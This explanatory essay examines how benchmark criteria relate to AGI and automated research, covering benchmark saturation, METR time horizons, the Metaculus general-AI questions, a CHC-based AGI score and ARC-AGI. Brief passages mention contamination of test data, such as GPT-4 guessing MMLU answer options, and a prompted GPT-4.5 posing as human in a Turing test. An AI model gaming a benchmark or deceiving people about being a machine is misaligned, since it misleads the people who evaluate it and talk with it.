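# Benchmark-based AI milestones and what they imply for AGI and the automation of science

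## Criteria, outcomes and what links them

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern large, loosely defined events. The best known is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Others are the automation of scientific research and of most jobs. Because nobody has settled where these events begin, forecasters commonly predict something narrower instead, such as a test score, a solved mathematical problem or the length of task an AI system can complete. A narrow, checkable condition like this is a criterion, and the event the forecaster cares about is the outcome. A forecaster can predict the criterion exactly and still be badly wrong about the outcome, so the forecast needs a separate argument that the two are linked.

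### Why AGI needs a written criterion

The forecast "AGI by 2030" cannot be scored as it stands because it does not specify what would count as AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen took it to be AGI and the management scholar Ethan Mollick described it as a "jagged AGI", while other observers thought the improvement marginal, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). Given this disagreement, there would have been no agreed way to score a forecast of AGI by the middle of that year.

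Older predictions have the same defect. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, but he did not specify how well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND, cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines. The analysis found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

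OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too loose to settle a contract dispute. Willison (2026) traces later versions of the wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement that journalists later reported, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. In October 2025, the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration that AGI had been achieved. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with fixed end dates and with payments that no longer depend on technological progress.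 Willison reads this as the end of the clause.

Forecasting platforms, where people post probabilities for future events, handle the difficulty by attaching resolution criteria to each question. These are written rules that decide whether and when the event has happened. The guide *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of a term too ambiguous to use. Such rules can go wrong in more than one way. Juan Gil of the research group Rethink Priorities, in *types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the market resolved to "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. Gil also describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100. That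 wording stayed close to what the bettors cared about, but they needed an arbiter to decide what counted as a restaurant and as regularly selling.

A good criterion has to be checkable and track something that matters, but these demands are in tension. Gil suggests that a vaguer rule with a trusted arbiter may work better when a precise rule is likely to miss what matters.

A criterion also has to be forecastable. People need something to reason from, such as a past trend, and a date close enough that they can learn from their mistakes. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record on an event that happens at most once. They caution that forecasters who do well on short-term, well-specified questions may still do poorly on long-term, vague ones. They also expect precise criteria to lead to earlier predicted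 dates, because a narrower target is usually easier to meet.

### Benchmarks, saturation and time horizons

Many criteria for AI rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, while human experts score roughly 90%. "A model scores above 90% on MMLU by the end of 2025" would be a checkable criterion.

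After GPT-4, many leading models scored in the high 80s on MMLU. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that scores were so near its ceiling that it no longer separated better systems from worse ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation using the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores. Dividing that gap by its standard error, which is the size of difference that chance alone would readily produce, gives a ratio *R*. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which runs from 0 to 1, and values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation.

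Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 100, so that a few very large tests do not dominate the comparison. The standard error is then about 4.4 percentage points, *R* is 0.45 and the index is about 0.8, which is high. If the fifth-best model had scored 80%, the index would be about 0.02.

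Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The ranking of benchmarks is more robust than that count. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which models were all stuck at 30% would look saturated too. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" and stress that even true saturation need not mean that AI has mastered the underlying skill.

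AI systems can also be measured by their time horizon rather than by a percentage score on a fixed test. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organization METR updates as it tests new systems, puts the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes on a set of mostly software tasks. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 worked on them. AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

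At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate still varies from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Time horizons have no natural maximum, but measuring long ones requires enough long tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

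### Outcomes and the three stages

The outcomes linked to these criteria differ more than their names suggest. Sarma and colleagues use AGI for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, is usually more demanding, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same term for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, and the RAND review includes both definitions. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Automated research can mean that AI does nearly all the work of improving AI, which might speed up everything else, or that AI conducts science in general, from hypothesis to experiment.

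Some of these outcomes are machine abilities and others are effects on the world, so Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is capability, when a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people use that ability in widely available products or ordinary workflows. The third is societal transformation, when the effects become measurable in productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

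Most criteria test only capability. Exams, proofs and time horizons show what a system does in controlled conditions, before anyone has reorganized a firm around it. The $100 billion profit test in the OpenAI agreement was unusual because it came closer to measuring deployment.

How much this matters depends on how long the gap between the stages is, and the evidence on that is mixed. Productivity gains from electrification in US manufacturing came two to four decades after it was first adopted. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues accept that very capable AI might help speed up its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the slow cases. They argue that whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work is a fact about the world that no laboratory test can establish. For instance, an AI could not do the whole job of a medical researcher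 unless society let it run large experiments on people. They conclude that it makes sense to call a system AGI only in retrospect.

That conclusion is persuasive for economic outcomes but much less so for dangerous ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. In such cases, a capability test comes close to measuring the danger itself.

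### Necessary, sufficient, or evidence

People who cite a criterion may be making any of three claims, often without choosing between them. The first is that the criterion is necessary, so the outcome cannot arrive unless AI meets it. The second is that it is sufficient, so once AI meets it, the outcome has arrived or must follow. The third and most modest is that AI meeting the criterion is evidence, which should raise confidence in the outcome by some amount.

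Philosophers have considered these readings for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. Passing is a poor necessary condition for intelligence, since an intelligent creature might fail because it does not share human customs or refuses to pretend. Ned Block argued that passing is not sufficient either. He imagined a machine, "Blockhead", that stores a ready-made response to every possible input and so would converse perfectly but, in his view, have no intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* favours the evidential reading, on which a pass makes intelligence more probable, and passing many long sessions with expert judges is stronger evidence than passing one short chat. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science differs on what Turing meant, holding that he took success as sufficient but not necessary for thinking.

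Makers of AI tests often deny that a high score would be enough to establish that AI has reached AGI or can automate all work. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper behind a benchmark of very hard academic questions, cautions that a high score alone would not suggest autonomous research ability or AGI, because the questions, unlike research, are closed-ended. METR likewise denies that an eight-hour time horizon would mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they suit a newcomer with little background knowledge. A computer can also score them, but most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can grade.

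That leaves evidence, and evidence comes in degrees. Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that a forecaster gives some outcome a 10% chance of being near, say within five years. AI then meets a criterion. To update, the forecaster needs to know how often AI would have met it by now if the outcome were near, and how often if it were not. Put these at 95% and 50%. By Bayes' rule, the new chance that the outcome is near is

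(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.095 ÷ 0.545, or about 17%.

If the second figure is 5% instead of 50%, the same calculation gives 0.095 ÷ 0.14, or about 68%.

| If the outcome is near, AI meets the criterion | If it is not near, AI meets the criterion | Chance it is near, once AI meets the criterion | Chance it is near, while AI has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 50% of the time | about 17% | about 1% |
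| 95% of the time | 5% of the time | about 68% | about 0.6% |

Both criteria are almost necessary for the outcome, so both are informative while AI still fails them. They differ only in what success would show, which depends on how easily AI could meet each criterion without the outcome being near. The first figure would be 100% for a strictly necessary criterion, and the second would be 0% for a strictly sufficient one.

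The second figure can also rise after someone publishes the criterion, because developers may train towards the test or its questions may leak into the training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that it had seen them before. A high score is weaker evidence if the model has already seen the questions. Adding criteria also helps less than it seems to, because the successes may not be independent. Two independent successes of the weaker kind in the table would raise the 10% to about 29%, but if AI passes two exams through the same skill at answering exam questions, the second pass adds little evidence.

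Forecasters can't look up these percentages. They have no past arrivals of AGI from which to count how often a criterion gave a false alarm, so they have to estimate the second figure by reasoning about what the tasks require and what they leave out.

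## The Metaculus questions on general AI

Two of the most widely quoted forecasts of AGI come from Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January. In August, the forecaster Matthew Barnett added a more demanding question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each requires a single AI system to meet four criteria.

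| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% on MMLU |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS at the first attempt |
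| Action | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given a suitable robot body and instructions that a person could read |

### What the items require

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges chatted by text with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. The harder Metaculus question includes an adversarial test in which the judges also ask difficult questions designed to favor the human participants.

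A Winograd schema is a sentence in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a reader knows that "it" is the trophy. APPS is a set of programming problems from 2021. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts.

Barnett's question has changed since it opened. In June 2022 it required at least 75% on every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average, according to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, which reproduces both sets of criteria. By March 2026 only the 90% average remained, as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows. Forecasters in 2022 and 2026 were therefore answering slightly different questions.

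Both questions also require "a single unified software system". The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test problem or name the objects it sees while it plays the game or builds the car. This rules out a bundle of specialist programs, such as a chatbot wired to a separate Atari player, but still allows narrow training. Someone could train one language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, and the same network would then handle all three without becoming more general in any other way.

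Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of Barnett's question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. This copy can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that satisfies every item, or a developer can state confidently and credibly that an existing system is able to. If neither happens, Barnett and two AI experts of his choice can decide by majority vote.

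A developer cannot meet these rules just by announcing AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Their statements therefore don't show that any system has met the MMLU or model-car requirements.

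### Why the weaker question is still open

Both questions were still open in the latest Metaculus listing, which dates from between July and October 2026. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of the weaker question's four items as done. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only Montezuma's Revenge.

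The count is generous. Its three successes come from three different models, although the question requires one system to do everything. This probably matters little, since later models can generally do what earlier ones could, but the individual items have problems too.

GPT-3 is an odd choice for the Winograd schemas. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, it scored just under 90% on the original schemas and about 78% on WinoGrande, the more robust set named as an example in the question. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023. Today's models are far stronger, so this item is probably not what keeps the question open.

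The score required by the SAT item is easy to reach. A 600 was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4. But the question also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to verify because developers rarely publish what they train on. A model trained on much of the web has very likely seen more than ten, so a strict reading could disqualify every leading model, however good its mathematics.

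The usual evidence for the Turing test is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Judges held simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI, then chose which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time. It clearly passed a short test with ordinary judges, but it is harder to say whether that test is "of the type" that would have won a Loebner silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, an essay from May 2023, argues that the Loebner requirement was the hardest of the four items because it was the only adversarial one.

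The Loebner Prize contest was last held in 2019, in a very different format without judges, so nobody can now settle the matter by entering a program. The weaker question allows an equivalent test, but someone has to organize one and someone has to decide that it is close enough. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), did not allow an equivalent test. It opened in September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month later. Its five forecasters had given a median date of July 2031.

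Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game from the 1980s, requires a long series of correct moves before the player scores any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets very little feedback. Specialist programs have nonetheless played it well, and the difficulty is the question's limit on playing time. Atari-playing programs commonly train on 200 million frames, which at 60 frames a second is about 926 hours of play, more than nine times the limit. A general model might need far less practice because it has already learned what keys, ladders and skulls are, but it would have to play from the screen with the standard controls.

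Forecasters noticed early that the Montezuma's Revenge requirement could matter. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible* was amused that an AI built for text might fall short only because it could not play the game. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a post on the blog whybyfire, considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 appeared alongside Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games. But those were two separate systems, and the unified-system requirement is meant to rule out such combinations.

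AI may now be able to learn Montezuma's Revenge. In August 2025, the 61 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave a median date of February 2026 for an AI that learns the game in under 30 minutes. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored between 62.7% and 99.9% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, depending on the software around it. A company with a model like that gains little by having it spend 100 hours on an old Atari game. The question is most likely still open because nobody has tested a single current model on all four items under the stated conditions. Resolving a forecast about general AI can therefore depend on a discontinued prize, an undisclosed training set and a game that few developers have a reason to test.

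### Progress on the harder question

AI has plainly met only one of Barnett's four items, the MMLU average, on which OpenAI's o1 model scored about 92% in 2024. In *Forecasting AGI*, Ånestrand judged that robotics and coding lagged behind the other items. AI coding has improved a great deal since, but developers now advertise results on newer tests than APPS. As with Montezuma's Revenge, AI may be able to do the task long before anyone publishes the score that the question requires.

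Assembling the model car is a real test of ability, and the only physical task in either question. Because Barnett's question requires it, an AI that could do every office job but could not control a robot would not resolve the question, even though its effects on the economy would still be enormous. The task is not necessary for AGI if AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

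The two-hour Turing test raises a subtler difficulty, which Barnett returned to in a separate question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of conversation with the judges. "Informed" means that the judges and the human participants are all experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, while the human participants try to show that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, the AI would pass if half the judges picked a human as their best guess for the machine.

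In October 2025, the median forecast from 175 forecasters was that an AI would pass this test in May 2029. At about the same time, 525 forecasters on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass a different version before 2030. That version comes from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The difference shows how much forecasts depend on a Turing test's judges and rules.

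The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used such a test, adapted from a Metaculus question, to define AGI in its timeline forecasts. To pass, an AI had to compete with a top-5% human who could consult experts, and at least half the judges had to rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Samotsvety acknowledged that the definition was flawed because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable.

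This is a practical problem for commercial AI systems. A judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a refusal in the developer's usual style immediately identifies the machine, however intelligent it is. One trader on Manifold's *AGI when* expected a pass to be delayed by years because somebody has to bother to run the test and somebody has to build a leading model that will pose as human. Jones and Bergen's result weakens this argument somewhat, since a prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 pose as a person for five minutes. A two-hour test would give expert judges many more chances to trigger a refusal.

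### How the median dates moved

The community forecasts have shifted more than headlines about any single date suggest. The number of people forecasting the weaker question grew from 497 in June 2022 to about 1,800 by the second half of 2026, while the number forecasting the harder one grew from 239 to about 1,900.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
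|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | October 2028 | April 2038 | Transpolitica |
| December 2024 | October 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | Barnett |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

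The harder question's median has moved more than seven years earlier since 2022. It moved three and a half years later between February and October 2025, then earlier again in 2026. The weaker question's median shows a net change of only 13 months. At one point between 2022 and the end of 2025, it was as early as October 18, 2025, a date recorded on Manifold, but the question was still open after that day.

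The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagree. In the latest listing, the middle half of the forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

The gap between the two medians has shrunk from nine and a half years to a little over three, even though the harder set of items still includes a robot that builds a model car.

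### The written rules or the word "AGI"

The meaning of these dates depends on what people were forecasting. The question titles refer to the arrival of a "general AI system", and readers often repeat the medians as dates for AGI, but the resolution rules cover only the listed items. Forecasters have argued for years about whether the community is predicting the arrival of a general AI system or only the completion of those items.

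Those who trust the medians point out that regular Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's rules differ from its title, and that their scores depend on it. Skeptics doubt that most people read the rules closely, partly because the median dates are too early for anyone who did. They argue that if a single refusal can lose a Turing test and ten old exam papers can void an SAT score, a literal reader should expect a long wait, however AI develops.

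The movements in the table offer a little evidence that some forecasters consider the questions' specific tests rather than only reporting a feeling about when AGI will come. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later, while the median for general AI moved about eight months earlier. If everyone were reporting only a feeling about AGI, the two should have moved in the same direction. The pattern fits better with forecasters who saw that time was passing and nobody was running the weaker question's tests. Later in 2026 both medians moved earlier, which either explanation fits, because faster progress makes every requirement easier to meet and also makes AGI feel closer.

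Another dispute is whether the question is worth answering as literally written. Every item except the video game and the model car takes a person a few hours at most. An AI could satisfy the whole list and still be unable to carry out a project lasting several weeks, which it would need to do to replace most office workers. Satisfying the list is therefore not sufficient for AGI, and the model car and the Turing test suggest that it is not necessary either.

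Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* estimates the probability of the first of those failures. It resolves "yes" if the market's creator finds it absurd to call the AI that resolves Barnett's question AGI. As a rough guide, the creator considers whether the system has some fundamental limitation that would stop it from running a company, developing new medicines or fighting a war. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak. Only seven people had traded on it, for trivial amounts of play money, so the figure is very weak evidence. Unlike the main questions, though, the market estimates how likely the outcome is once AI has met the criterion.

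### What forecasters expect to follow

Metaculus hosts a set of linked questions about the world after AGI. The crowd's answers estimate what AI that met the criterion would lead to. The figures below come from the latest Metaculus listing.

| Question | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 | 357 |
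| World economic growth per year, five years after AGI | 7.41% | 3.38% to 11.6% | 35 |
| US employment-to-population ratio, five years after AGI | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |
| Human extinction, five years after AGI | 1% chance | | 168 |

The expected gap between weak AGI and superintelligence has narrowed to 28 months. In November 2024, 283 forecasters put it at 42.2 months on *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question by the Metaculus user casens. The current figure does not fit well with the main questions. Adding 28 months to the median for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. But a superintelligent system, in any ordinary sense of the word, should be able to pass Barnett's test items, except possibly the model car.

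Medians from different groups of people do not have to add up, and the range here is wide, from under nine months to almost ten years. Still, the mismatch suggests that many of the 357 forecasters imagined a "weak AGI" more capable than a chatbot that can also play Montezuma's Revenge. If they had considered only the listed items, it would be hard to see why success on them should mean that superintelligence was approaching.

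The economic forecasts are dramatic for jobs and milder for growth. Around 60% of the US working-age population currently has a job, so a fall to 39.7% would eliminate about a third of jobs. World growth of 7.41% would be more than twice the recent rate of about 3%, and would double the economy in under ten years instead of more than 20. That is well below the explosive growth some people expect from AGI. The growth forecast has also come down from 9.45% in June 2025, when 32 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024).

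An older Metaculus question, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), produced a more extreme answer. It concerns the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any previous year. In March 2025 its 63 forecasters predicted that this would come 4.16 years after AGI. This and the growth forecast are compatible only if growth is very uneven. For example, one year at 25% and four years at 3% average about 7% a year. The lower quartile was about a year and a half before AGI, so the forecasters gave roughly a one in four chance that AI, or something else, would transform the economy well before a system qualified as AGI.

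These questions have 28 or 35 participants, so a handful of people can move the medians. The questions cannot resolve until years after AGI, so forecasters get no feedback before then, and a correct forecast of extinction can never be rewarded. Forecasters may also interpret "AGI" in the titles differently. One who imagines software that replaces most office workers has much more reason to predict a collapse in employment than one who imagines a system that has passed four tests and that companies have barely begun to use.

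## Measuring AGI with tests of human abilities

The Metaculus criteria combine a few unrelated tasks, so an AI could meet all of them without being tested on most human mental abilities. Psychologists have built a much fuller inventory of these abilities over more than a century of testing people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns that inventory into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet took a different approach in 2019 with puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that test how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows.

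### Ten abilities and a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence to decide which abilities to include. The evidence for this theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, someone who scores high on one vocabulary test will usually do well on another, but may still have slow reactions.

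CHC theory arranges abilities in three levels. General intelligence is at the top, with broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it and many narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this scheme into ten areas, each weighted 10%.

| Area (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
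| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
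| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Within each area, the narrow abilities share the ten points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, while deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) are worth two each. Planning and adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback) are worth one each. GPT-5 earned half marks for induction, full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, and nothing for adaptation, so it scored 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. The total is the sum of the ten area scores.

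These numbers come from a framework that describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the questions, but two graders could reach different totals for the same model.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the most striking result. The tasks test whether a system can retain new information, such as the ending of a novel draft it read yesterday or a formatting standard the user explained earlier in the week. A chatbot can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at one time, but Hendrycks and colleagues count that as working memory. They call the use of long context windows in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion", meaning that one strong ability hides the lack of another. They argue that this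 workaround takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues judged a score of 100% unlikely within the next year. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it had no newer score to check that forecast against. Newer models would probably gain points for reasoning and vision. Their memory storage score is harder to guess because it would depend on whether a grader gave credit for the saved notes and chat histories that companies now attach to their models.

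### How the total can mislead

An average score can hide the lack of an ability that many others depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia and be of limited use. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but their total is a simple sum, so a high score in mathematics can make up for a zero in memory storage. They accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside it.

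*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean instead, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. A single zero then drags down the result. For working memory, GPT-5 had 100% on text, 0% on sound, 25% on images and 50% on tasks that combine the senses. The ordinary average of those four is about 44%, but the paper's geometric mean is 1.9%. (A strict geometric mean would be exactly zero, so the calculation must put a tiny positive number in place of the 0%.)

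This correction makes the result too sensitive to small changes in a very low score. The strict geometric mean of GPT-5's ten area scores is zero because it scored zero on memory storage. If it had earned just one of the ten points for memory storage, the geometric mean would be about 49%, while the ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 58%. The ordinary total, however, penalizes a complete lack of memory storage by only ten points.

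The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes, as an illustration, 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed. Applying its full set of weights to the published scores raises GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%, which is modest compared with the effect of switching to a geometric mean. The new weights also make the amnesia problem slightly worse, because a system perfect at everything except memory storage would now score 93%.

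### What human tests measure in a machine

Short tests work well on people because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits will usually also do well on other tasks that require holding information in mind, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a few minutes of testing. But a simple computer program can store a million digits and do nothing else, so its test result would be accurate without being evidence of the wider ability.

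In a milder case from the published scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, although GPT-5 handles long documents much better. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this improvement appears under reading comprehension instead. GPT-4 also scored eight out of ten for knowledge and zero for reasoning, an overall profile that would be very strange in a person.

Some evidence suggests that AI abilities also rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities are strongly correlated with the computing power used in training. But this does not show that machine abilities divide into the same ten groups as human ones. Testing many narrow abilities directly, as the framework does, reduces this problem because the grader has less to infer from each result.

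Even a perfectly measured score would not show what the AI could do in the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation. They define separate milestones for "Recursive AI", which can conduct all of AI research without people, and "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They also note that important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI. An AI that did research entirely through text and code could lose nearly all the points for hearing and many of those for vision and still transform its field, so automating AI research does not require a score of 100%.

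### ARC-AGI and the learning of new skills

Chollet objects that practice can substitute for intelligence on most AI tests. A system that has seen enough algebra problems can solve the next one even if it can't handle anything unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the latest version of his benchmark, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

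In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. Suppose the first grid in each pair contains several green outlines, and in the second the closed outlines are filled with yellow while the ones with a gap remain empty. A person sees within seconds that the rule is "fill the closed shapes". Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorizing old answers should help little.

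| Version | Launch | Tasks | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | Most AI below 20% until 2024 | o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Grid puzzles with more complex combinations of rules | o3: about 3% (April 2025) | GPT-5.6: 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | Best model: 0.51% (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% (September 2026) |

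The first version of the benchmark lasted five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmark, credits a 2024 contest with speeding up progress. Models beat the second version much faster. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists a verified score of 54% in December 2025 and scores of 83% to 85% from OpenAI and Google models by March 2026. Models beat the third version in about six months.

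ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a set of legal actions. It must find out by acting what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

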